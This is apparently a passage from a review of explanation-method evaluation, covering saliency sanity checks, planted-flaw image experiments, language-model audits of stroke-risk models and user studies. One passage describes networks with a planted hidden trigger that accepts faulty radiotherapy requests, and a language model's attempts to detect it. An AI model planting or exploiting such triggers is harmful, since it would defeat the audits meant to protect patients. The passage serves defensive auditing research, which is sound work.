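Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, can answer Oh and Jin that some claims need only a model that tracks the world, whether or not it works as the world does. For example, a sailor can trust a tide table without knowing what causes tides. Oh and Jin, who attribute this view to the philosopher Juan Durán, accept it for predictions but reject it for claims about mechanisms, because a model's success at predicting outcomes doesn't show that it gets the mechanisms right.

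A reliabilist could go further and ask for that second kind of record. Suppose researchers in some field had explained many models, tested the suggested mechanisms by experiment, and found that a certain share held up. That share would be a reason to believe the next suggested mechanism to some degree before anyone tested it. This is consistent with Oh and Jin's argument, since the record would come from experiments and not from the models. But someone would have to do the experiments first, and a record from one field may not carry over to another.

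Suppose there are ten possible mechanisms, all equally likely, and such a record shows that models in this field have the true one 30% of the time and otherwise one of the ten at random. If a faithful explanation reveals mechanism X in a model, the probability that X is the true mechanism rises from 10% to 37%. The explanation is useful evidence, but X is still more likely to be wrong than right. If models never did better than chance at finding the mechanism, the same explanation would leave the probability at 10%. A scientist can't tell which of these situations applies from perfect predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation alone.

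Oh and Jin themselves defend a modest use of explanations, as a source of hypotheses about how a phenomenon might work. They still want each hypothesis to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or at least be testable. The last condition is easy to meet, so in practice their view permits most of what scientists do with explanations, as long as the scientists follow up with experiments. Some hypotheses drawn from models have later held up on new patients or in the laboratory.

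A hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true may be worth testing if the experiment is cheap and a discovery would be valuable. Explanations should then be judged by whether they lead to more discoveries per experiment than alternatives such as asking an expert or testing the features that correlate most strongly with the outcome. One reason to include correlations in the comparison is that they did at least as well as SHAP in Flaxman and colleagues' simulations.

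## Experiments with planted flaws in image models

Researchers plant a flaw in a model or its data to measure how often heatmaps miss a flaw or point to one that isn't there. For example, they add a watermark to pictures of dogs but not cats. They train one model on these pictures and another on pictures without watermarks. A good heatmap highlights the watermark for the first model but not for the second.

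False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose that one model in ten relies on a watermark, and that heatmaps highlight the watermark for 90% of those models. If heatmaps also highlight it for 80% of the models that don't rely on it, a highlighted watermark raises the probability that a model relies on it only from 10% to 11%. If they highlight it for 5% of the models that don't rely on it, the probability rises to 67%.

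### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps change when a network loses everything it has learned. They took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of a training set and trained smaller networks on it until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks do no better than guessing on new pictures.

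Plain gradients, which score each pixel by the slope of the output, changed substantially in both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from the activity of a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation works like plain gradients but discards negative values at every layer as it moves backward through the network. Its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights became random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

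The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. After they randomised several blocks, the outline of a bird was still visible. The sizes of the scores still resembled the original ones, but when the comparison included their signs, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues explain this by the way such methods calculate a score. Roughly, they multiply each pixel's value by a slope:

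score = pixel value × slope

In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so they score 0 whatever the slope. The digit's shape therefore shows up in the heatmap of any network, including a random one. Someone who looks only at where a heatmap is bright could mistake the random network's heatmap for a sensible explanation.

A method that passes these tests could still be wrong about which pixels matter. A failure can also depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. They highlighted the object that mattered, and their heatmaps for a random network looked different. In a picture with a single object, almost any heatmap will outline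 that object, which makes it harder to tell a good method from a bad one.

### Flaws that a network has to use

A planted flaw shows what a correct explanation should contain only if the model uses the flaw. In an earlier experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which dogs and birds had different backgrounds, and assumed that it relied on the backgrounds. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same pictures. Their network could classify the pictures accurately from the backgrounds alone or from the animals alone, so nobody could say what a correct heatmap would show.

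They solved the problem by making the labels independent of the original pictures. They collected photographs of similar bird species and, for each pair of species, replaced every label with the result of a coin toss. They then altered the photographs with a positive label in one of five ways: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. A network that classifies nearly all new photographs correctly must therefore be using the alteration.

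Of 100 networks, 70 were right more than 95% of the time. For these, the researchers measured how much of the heatmap lay in the region R that the alteration could affect:

share = Σ |sᵢ| for pixels in R / Σ |sᵢ| for all pixels

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69%. Since the altered region covered 40% of the picture on average, scores scattered at random would have given a share of about 40%.

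The methods were often better at detecting a watermark when its presence was the clue than when its absence was. None reliably revealed faint alterations, which are the ones an auditor is most likely to overlook.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how much the network needed the alteration. They kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, so the bird itself could predict the label with an accuracy of at most r. Shapley values show how much credit the alteration should get. Treat the altered region and the rest of the picture as two players, and accuracy as the payoff. With neither, the network is right half the time. With the alteration, a nearly perfect network is always right. The alteration therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives

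share of the alteration ≥ 1.5 − r

The alteration should get all the credit at r = 0.5 and at least 70% at r = 0.8. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as it should, but the share it gave to the other alterations showed no such trend, although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

The researchers advise developers to test their planned method before auditing a model, by training a similar model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it.

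### Artefacts the user doesn't know about

In these tests the researchers knew which flaw to look for, but an engineer who receives a finished network may not know that it relies on a hospital's tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They planted a tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in the pictures of one class.

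The researchers checked each network with an intervention test, adding the artefact to pictures it had assigned to other classes and counting how often its answer switched to the class with the artefact. A network counted as flawed if more than 85% of the answers switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

The researchers then compared heatmaps of tagged pictures with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The score should be high for the flawed network and low for the sound one.

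| Method | Bone age: flawed / sound | Knees: flawed / sound | Dogs: flawed / sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The methods marked the tag for both flawed and sound networks. On dogs, the scores for the two were almost the same, and plain gradients marked the tag slightly more for the sound network. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, scored highest for the flawed networks but also gave the most false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

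An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have only pictures without it. The researchers therefore compared the two networks' heatmaps of clean pictures, and concluded that these would not alert anyone to the flaw. The similarity scores are hard to interpret. For three of the four methods they were between 0.32 and 0.42, which the researchers class as weak. But two sound networks trained separately might differ just as much, so even a large difference may not be a useful warning.

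They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed network, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which estimates how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. A control group saw only the predictions.

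People who had not been warned about artefacts gave the flawed network a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one. None of the explanations led them to reject it conclusively. Among people who had been warned, only those with TCAV rejected it conclusively, giving it a median rating of 2. The warning also lowered the sound network's median rating from 4 to 3 among people with TCAV and in the control group, so it may have worked partly by making people more suspicious in general.

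### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the similarity scores were a poor way to judge explanations. They made ideal heatmaps, which marked a planted stripe for a flawed model and the object for a sound one, and compared them with pure noise. On the test for known artefacts, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the false-alarm test, where a high score is bad, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.990 even though they never gave a false alarm.

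This shows that the scores mean little without a baseline for the pictures being compared. The X-ray results weren't necessarily noise, though, because Cardozo and colleagues used small pictures of simple shapes. The 2022 study had checked larger pictures and found similarities below 0.001 between random images and below 0.005 between natural ones.

Their alternative is to train a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model it explains is flawed. If the classifier's accuracy is no better than 50%, the explanation probably contains no usable information about the flaw. They trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models for each artefact, used 70 of each to train the classifier and tested it on the other 30 of each.

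| Artefact | Accuracy with heatmaps of flat shapes | Accuracy with heatmaps of 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 80% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 72% | 98.7% |

The heatmaps came from integrated gradients. For the 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even when the picture had no artefact and showed a shape from an unaffected class. People could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

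The classifier had a great advantage over the engineer because it had learned from heatmaps of 70 models with the same artefact. An engineer who could produce such heatmaps would already know what to look for. The flawed models had also been trained on different pictures than the sound ones, and the classifier may have detected a side effect of that difference. The experiment still shows that heatmaps can contain information about a flaw that people don't notice, a possibility the 2022 study could not rule out.

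### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues published the most direct challenge to audits with heatmaps, *Feature salience*. They tested whether heatmaps mark a watermark because the network has learned to use it or because it stands out in the picture. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of each had it. The third version had no watermarks.

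They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starting points. The table shows the average AUC.

| Training pictures | Tested on class-linked pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned a shortcut, since their scores fell by 0.13 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. The networks trained on balanced pictures did about equally well on all three tests.

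The researchers then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps for all the networks. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels, ignoring signs:

relative importance = mean |score| in the watermark / mean |score| in the whole picture

A value of 1 means the heatmap did not emphasize the watermark. If heatmaps reflected shortcuts, the value would be clearly highest for the class-linked networks. If they reflected suppression, meaning that a network uses the watermark's pixels to remove it from the animal underneath, the value would be higher for the balanced networks than for those that had never seen a watermark. If they reflected novelty, the value would be high only for the networks trained without watermarks. If they mainly reflected what stands out, the value would be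 high for all the networks.

The next table shows the averages for pictures with the watermark. The last two rows are for heatmaps made from the output of an edge filter and from the brightness of the picture, so their values are the same for every network.

| Method | Class-linked networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
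| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP (Shapley values estimated from gradients) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε version | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ version | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Brightness of the picture | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In pictures without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 with every method. The methods therefore gave the watermark extra importance whatever the network had learned. An auditor comparing the three kinds of network would have been most suspicious of those that had never seen a watermark in training.

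Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark in a picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in relative importance, while whether the network came from the class-linked or the balanced version explained 2% or 3%. Including pictures without watermarks lowers the second percentage, because the networks' heatmaps for those pictures were nearly alike. But the networks' averages for watermarked pictures were also close, with the largest gap (2.0 against 1.7) for the αβ version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The results were similar when the watermark appeared in a different place in each picture.

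Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps depend mainly on the test picture and little on the model. Their evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The networks trained without watermarks still responded to them, since their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced pictures. If a watermark changes a network's output, an accurate heatmap should mark it. The balanced networks may also have responded to the watermark, using it as a suppressor. Comparing each network's output for the two copies of a picture would show how much of the extra importance reflected a real response.

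Whether these heatmaps were wrong about the networks makes little difference to an auditor looking for shortcuts, because a heatmap that marked the watermark was almost as likely to come from a network that had learned no shortcut as from one that had.

The measurement also ignored whether attributions were positive or negative. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a network that has learned to associate it with dogs, but could count either way in a network whose output it merely disrupts. Random weights scrambled the signs of integrated gradients but left the outlines intact, so the signs might have distinguished the class-linked networks from the others.

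### The same pictures with inverted colours

The watermark was light, so it added edges and made its area brighter. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same pictures with the pixel values reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The new networks performed like the originals. An edge filter that ignores signs gives the same result in either encoding.

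Gradient SHAP and the ε version of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the class-linked and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the αβ version of layer-wise relevance propagation still gave the watermark extra importance.

This can happen when a method multiplies a pixel's value by a slope. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the output rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness. Its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In the reversed encoding, the pixel's value is 0.1 and the slope is −0.5, so the score is −0.05. The network's output is the same, but the magnitude of the pixel's score has fallen to a ninth.

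The scores differ because a baseline of zero means black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one. An auditor who uses the default settings may not realise that this can determine whether a watermark shows up.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the brightness of whole pictures in a set of 15,000 animal and 15,000 vehicle photographs. In the class-linked version, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures and 0.64 on balanced ones, so they had learned a strong shortcut. With four of the five methods, the importance of lightness rose in bright pictures and fell in dark ones, whatever the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures, but only for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

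### The horse-tag audit reconsidered

Clark and colleagues criticize the audit in which heatmaps led researchers to a source tag on pictures of horses. If heatmaps highlight watermarks even for networks that don't rely on watermarks, the heatmap in that audit was weak evidence of a shortcut. But the audit's conclusion rests on the cut-and-paste tests, which compare the classifier's answers directly and would be just as convincing without a heatmap.

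The neural network's heatmap of the same horse picture did not mark the tag, which gives the audit a partial control for false alarms. If heatmaps marked the tag only because it stood out, they should have marked it for both models. But this is a single comparison between two very different kinds of model, so it provides little evidence of how often false alarms occur. The classifier that relied on the tag also used Fisher vectors, whereas the 2026 experiment tested only convolutional networks.

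The criticism is stronger where a heatmap was the main evidence, as in the search of ImageNet, which found watermarks by grouping similar heatmaps. These heatmaps may be similar because watermarks stand out, even if the network does not use them. The findings are still a useful list of watermarks in the data, but each one needs an editing test before anyone can call it a flaw in the network.

Clark and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps of Atari games may have looked convincing for the same reason, because the ball and paddle contrast sharply with a plain background. This contrast can't explain why the tunnel's relevance in Breakout rose during training, since the researchers used the same game frames at every stage.

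### Methods and models that the experiment left out

The 2026 experiment tested five explanation methods, mostly at their default settings, on small convolutional networks trained from scratch. It did not cover LIME, Grad-CAM, data other than photographs, or transformers, the type of network behind most current language models and many image models.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* They trained a model to classify simple shapes and then added a bright pixel to the corner of some test pictures. The model could not have learned to use the pixel, but several of the four explanation methods they tried gave it importance. The four included LIME and occlusion, which covers part of a picture and records how much the output changes. A high occlusion score means that covering the pixel did change the output, so a high score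 in this test isn't necessarily a mistake about the model.

Results for one kind of network may not carry over to another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) compared heatmaps for four networks that classify defects in silicon wafers. The researchers blanked out pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the output fell, with a lower score meaning a faster fall. A transformer explained by its own attention weights scored 0.21, while three other networks explained by Grad-CAM scored between 0.43 and 0.53. The order of the networks reversed when the researchers blurred the pixels instead, which shows that a ranking of methods can depend on the test. They planted no flaws, so the study doesn't show which heatmaps were right.

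Researchers still commonly use planted flaws to promote new methods. *H-Sets* (2026) introduces a heatmap method and presents it as faithful because it marks a decoy patch next to a handwritten digit. By the reasoning of Clark and colleagues, this test needs a control network trained on pictures in which the patch is unrelated to the digit. If the method also marks the patch for that network, its success with the first network is only weak evidence that it is faithful.

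*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a more demanding design that increases the share of training pictures containing a shortcut. As the share rises, the network relies less on the pictures' real content and becomes less accurate on pictures without the shortcut. The importance that an explanation method gives to the real content should fall with that accuracy, so the two should be positively correlated. On photographs of faces, the correlation was −0.84 for one method, which imitates the network with a weighted sum of named concepts. This method gave the real content the most importance when every training picture had the shortcut and the network's accuracy on pictures without it had collapsed.

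## Blinded audits of models trained on tables of data

Audits for planted flaws are easier to score when models are trained on tables of data rather than images. The features in a table have names, such as age or blood pressure, so an auditor can report a flaw as a specific statement, such as that the model underestimates risk for women over 80. A program can then check that statement on the model. Liu and Yang (2026) used such checks in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* to test whether a language model can describe another model, find its flaws and discover something new about patients.

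An earlier paper, *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023), gave GPT-4 the curves of a glass-box model of deaths from pneumonia and asked what was surprising. GPT-4's list included the drop in risk at high creatinine, with aggressive treatment as a possible reason. The researchers did not test the surprises on new patients. When they asked the older GPT-3.5 for surprises without giving it any model, it made up five.

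### Eight models and 24 flawed copies

Liu and Yang used the records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Their models used 25 facts about each patient on entry, such as age, drowsiness and blood pressure, to predict one of two outcomes: death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. They trained the models on the 11,749 patients who entered the trial up to March 1995 and kept the 7,686 who entered later for testing.

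They trained four kinds of model for each outcome: a logistic regression, a glass-box model, gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) and a neural network. All eight models had an AUC between 0.789 and 0.794 on the later patients, so the opaque models were no more accurate than the others.

The researchers then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a function δ to its output:

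f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

The output f(x) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a risk of 50% to 27% and a risk of 20% to 8%.

| Flaw | What the researchers changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions | Women who had lost part of their field of vision |
| Reversed risk factor | Turned a factor's effect into its opposite | Atrial fibrillation lowers the predicted risk |
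| Implausible step | Raised or lowered the log-odds by 1 above a cut-off | Predicted risk suddenly drops above age 78 |

To reverse a factor, they set δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x₀)), where x₀ is the same patient with the factor at a reference value, such as "not drowsy". If drowsiness raised the log-odds by 0.8 in the original model, it lowered them by 0.8 in the copy.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could invent patients and run code to get the audited model's predictions for them, but it could not see patient records or, in the main test, the inside of the model. Its instructions did not mention planted flaws and were the same for an original model and its copies. It audited each of the 32 models in three separate sessions, for a total of 96 runs.

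Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before they trained the models, and programs applied the rules. Before the first run, they found that error messages could expose the code that added the flaws, and they closed the leak. After the 96 runs, they checked Astra's tool calls and found no attempts to look inside the models.

### A formula for each model

Astra had to describe each model with a formula:

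log-odds ≈ b₀ + Σ bⱼxⱼ + Σ cⱼ max(xⱼ − kⱼ, 0) + Σ dⱼₖxⱼxₖ

The "max" terms let a feature's effect change at a chosen value, so risk can, for example, climb faster after age 70. The products let two features interact.

The researchers compared each formula's output with the model's output for the later patients. Astra's formulas had an average R² of 0.976, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always giving the average output. A standard formula with 42 terms, of the kind an analyst might fit, averaged 0.959. Neural networks were the hardest models to describe, with an R² of 0.941 for Astra's formulas and 0.925 for the standard formula.

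Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, which is too long for a doctor to take in at a glance, though a program can test them. A formula can also have a high R² and still miss a serious flaw in the model. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 2 and a planted flaw lowers them by 1 for 6% of patients. A formula that missed only that flaw would still have an R² of about 0.97.

Giving Astra the model's weights (its fitted numbers) made little difference. For the two original neural networks, the average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 when Astra could only query predictions. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) had found the same with networks trained on simulated patients. When Astra had to read the weights without running code, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights. When it could run code, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks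 with up to 38,401 weights, and it did equally well with predictions alone. A company could therefore allow such an audit without handing over its model, but it would have to let the auditor submit invented cases, which The Markup could not do with Amazon's ranking.

### Planted flaws and long lists of problems

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the success rate is based on 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. The reversed factor had an effect of 0.29 in the original model, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. Most of the planted flaws were large, so the study provides little evidence of how well Astra would find subtle ones.

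A program that Liu and Yang wrote for the audits found all 24 flaws. It had an advantage over Astra, since they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors for stroke patients. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of problem to report, but Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge and choose its own search method. Liu and Yang had improved the program before the audits, after an early version found no underestimated groups in a trial on simulated outcomes.

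Astra also reported much else. The 96 runs produced 1,132 reports of problems, 1,089 of which a program could check on the audited model. Under the preset rule, a step or a group's deviation had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a supposedly reversed factor had to lower the risk on average. The researchers had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 655 of them (60%) did. They then looked at why:

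- 412 described something present in the model but smaller than 0.25.
- 79 were true for at least 5% of the training patients but not on average.
- 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described something they could not find in the model.

Nearly all the small problems were steps in the gradient-boosted trees and the glass-box models, whose curves are always made of steps. The median size was 0.15, enough to raise a predicted risk from 20% to 22.5%. The researchers chose these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size, so "present in the model" includes some steps too small to matter.

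The order of the list helps, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. But 21 of the 24 runs on original models also listed at least one problem. If one model in ten has a serious flaw, a listed problem raises the probability of a flaw only from 10% to about 11%. Checking the first problem on the list with a program is more informative. The first problem passed this check in at least 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models and in six of the 24 runs on originals, so a pass raises the probability to about 30%. Some of those six may be real faults that the original models learned from the data.

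### Relationships in later patients

Astra also had to list relationships in each model that doctors would not expect, such as two features that together raise the risk more than their separate effects suggest. Liu and Yang merged the runs on each original model and removed established risk factors, which left 601 relationships. They judged that a relationship held if a regression on the later patients, adjusted for all 25 features, gave an effect in the predicted direction and a 95% interval that excluded zero.

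For comparison, they scanned the training data with ordinary regressions and kept the strongest relationships. They also tested the models' strongest interactions, which they found with a standard formula, and random pairs of features with random directions.

| Source | Proposed | Held in later patients | Passed the same test on the training data | Held, among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
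| Astra | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 35 (10%) | 79 | 18 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |

The first comparison with the scan is unfair to Astra, because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. The last column gives a fairer comparison, and Astra and the scan are about equal there. Some relationships appear several times in these counts because Astra found them in more than one model. If each is counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's relationships passed the test on the training data and held in later patients. The scan also found 16 of those 19, and a longer scan might have found the other three.

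Even on the patients whose data the models were trained on, only 103 of the 601 relationships passed the test. The rest may be noise that the models learned and Astra accurately described, or effects too weak for a regression to detect.

Agreement between several models does not rule out noise. In the study with simulated patients, Liu and Yang trained three networks on random resamples of the same records. All three learned an interaction, absent from the simulation, between two laboratory values.

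Astra estimated the probability that each relationship would hold in later patients, but its estimates were less accurate than assigning 50% to every relationship. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the relationship held, 0 if not), was 0.30, where lower is better. Assigning 50% throughout would have scored 0.25.

These results come from one trial and one language model. The trial's data are public and researchers have analysed them many times, so Astra's training data may have included some of the findings, which would make its discoveries look better than they were. The later patients were in the same trial, so a relationship that held for them might not hold elsewhere.

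Explanations helped language models more in *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026), which planted patterns in public tables about subjects such as house prices and bike rentals. In one kind of question, a feature's effect rose to a peak and then fell, and the language model had to name the feature and locate the peak. Six language models that could analyse the tables with their own code answered 41.9% of the questions about features' effects correctly. Adding statistical summaries and the curves of a glass-box model raised this to 68.0%, but barely changed accuracy on questions about errors in the data, which went from 83.8% to 84.0%.

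The planted patterns may explain the different result. Jia and colleagues kept only clearly detectable patterns, and most effects involved one or two features, which is what a glass-box model displays. The stroke data may have had little strong signal left beyond the established risk factors. The questions also specified what kind of pattern the language models should look for. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the curves from that of the summaries.

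### Flaws of unannounced kinds

An auditor who doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect has a harder task. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested this on small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network was supposed to send requests that broke any of four rules to a physicist, and the rest to automated planning. The researchers planted flaws through the training data. For some networks, the training requests broke one rule only when they also broke another, so the network could fit the data without learning the first rule. Other networks learned an outdated safety threshold, or a hidden trigger that made them accept certain faulty requests.

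Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the four rules and a network's weights. It could not run code and was not told what kinds of flaw to look for. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 15 with an ignored rule or a wrong threshold but only one of the three with a trigger.

It was much worse at recognising sound networks. Of five, it cleared two without trouble and a third only tentatively, when the researchers made it answer after its time had run out. It reported a flaw that did not exist in the fourth, and its repair would have turned 2,018 correct decisions into wrong ones. It never reached a verdict on the fifth.

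Because the rules were exact, the researchers could find flaws in these networks more simply, by running about 400,000 test requests through each one and comparing its decisions with the rules. This check exposed every flawed network and took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks in the main test. The stroke models have no such rules to check against, because nobody knows the correct risk for each patient. Even in the radiotherapy study, the language model had written rules describing correct behaviour, so the test was only partly open-ended.

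### Predictors built from explanations

Liu and Yang judged Astra's formulas by how well they reproduced a model's output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, score standard explanation methods in a similar way. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, read off the curves at a new example's values, and add up the readings:

g(x) = constant + Σ cⱼ(xⱼ)

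In a partial dependence plot, the curve for a feature shows the model's average output when that feature is set to a given value and the others vary as they do in the data. For SHAP, the curve shows the feature's average Shapley value across training examples where the feature has roughly that value. When the researchers combine the curves, they fit only the constant to the model's predictions or to the outcomes.

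This differs from *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), which trains a transparent model to imitate a secret risk score. Such a model may do well because of its training, whereas Selbæk and Hammer want any success to come from the explanation. Using a language model to predict outputs from an explanation has a similar problem, since the model can make predictions without relying on the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns.

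The table shows how well the predictors did on real classification tasks, averaged over four kinds of opaque model.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| The opaque models themselves | 0.917 |
| Glass-box sum of curves, trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model, trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

The SHAP predictor scores nearly as well as the opaque models, but a plain linear model does too, which means that much of the SHAP predictor's score reflects how easy the tasks were. Comparing the predictors' outputs with the models' own outputs is a stricter test of the explanations. On the real datasets, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. LIME's average rose to 0.76 when the researchers rescaled its curves, which suggests that the curves had roughly the right shapes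 but the wrong scale.

Selbæk and Hammer see the results as modest support for using an accurate opaque model with explanations instead of a glass-box model. The case is weaker than it looks because their glass-box model had no terms for pairs of features, and adding them could have narrowed the gap in accuracy. There was no gap in accuracy between the two models on the stroke data. An opaque model's decisions also depend on interactions that the separate curves leave out.

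The score shows how well an explanation reproduces a model on data like the training data, which can differ from how the model responds to an edit. Suppose that two features always have equal values in the data, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the model multiplies them:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂

Each partial dependence curve is flat because the other feature averages zero. The predictor therefore gives everyone the same output and has an R² of 0. Each SHAP curve is (x² − 1)/2. Adding the two curves to the average output of 1 gives x², which is what the model returns whenever the features are equal, so the R² is 1. If the second feature changes from 2 to −2 while the first stays at 2, the model's output falls from 4 to −4, but the SHAP predictor still returns 4. An auditor who used the SHAP curves to predict the effect of that change would get the wrong answer, despite the R² of 1.

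The example also illustrates why the ranking of the methods depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, no sum of one-feature curves can match a model better than its partial dependence curves do. In their simulations with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, but it did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features were related. They left out another real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one model that the failure dominated the averages.

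The score does reliably detect damaged explanations. When the researchers added noise to the curves or shuffled their values, the score ranked the intact version higher 97% of the time. Two common measures of how concentrated an explanation is on a few features did so only about a third of the time, so they usually ranked the damaged version higher.

An explanation can score well even if people can't use it, since a predictor can add up 40 curves that nobody could keep in mind. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 cases in which analysts worked with a model's predictions. Explanations based on Shapley values made the analysts more confident but did not improve their performance.

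## Studies of people who use explanations to find errors

An explanation exposes a flaw only if the person who sees it notices the flaw and acts on it. Researchers test whether people do this by showing them a model with a known flaw and recording their decisions. Wrong predictions can reveal a flaw by themselves, so the most useful comparison is with people who see the same predictions without an explanation, though some of the best-known studies don't include this comparison.

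### Dog-breed networks with planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug in image networks. They first checked, without users, whether heatmaps from 15 attribution methods changed in ways that could reveal each bug.

| Bug | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|
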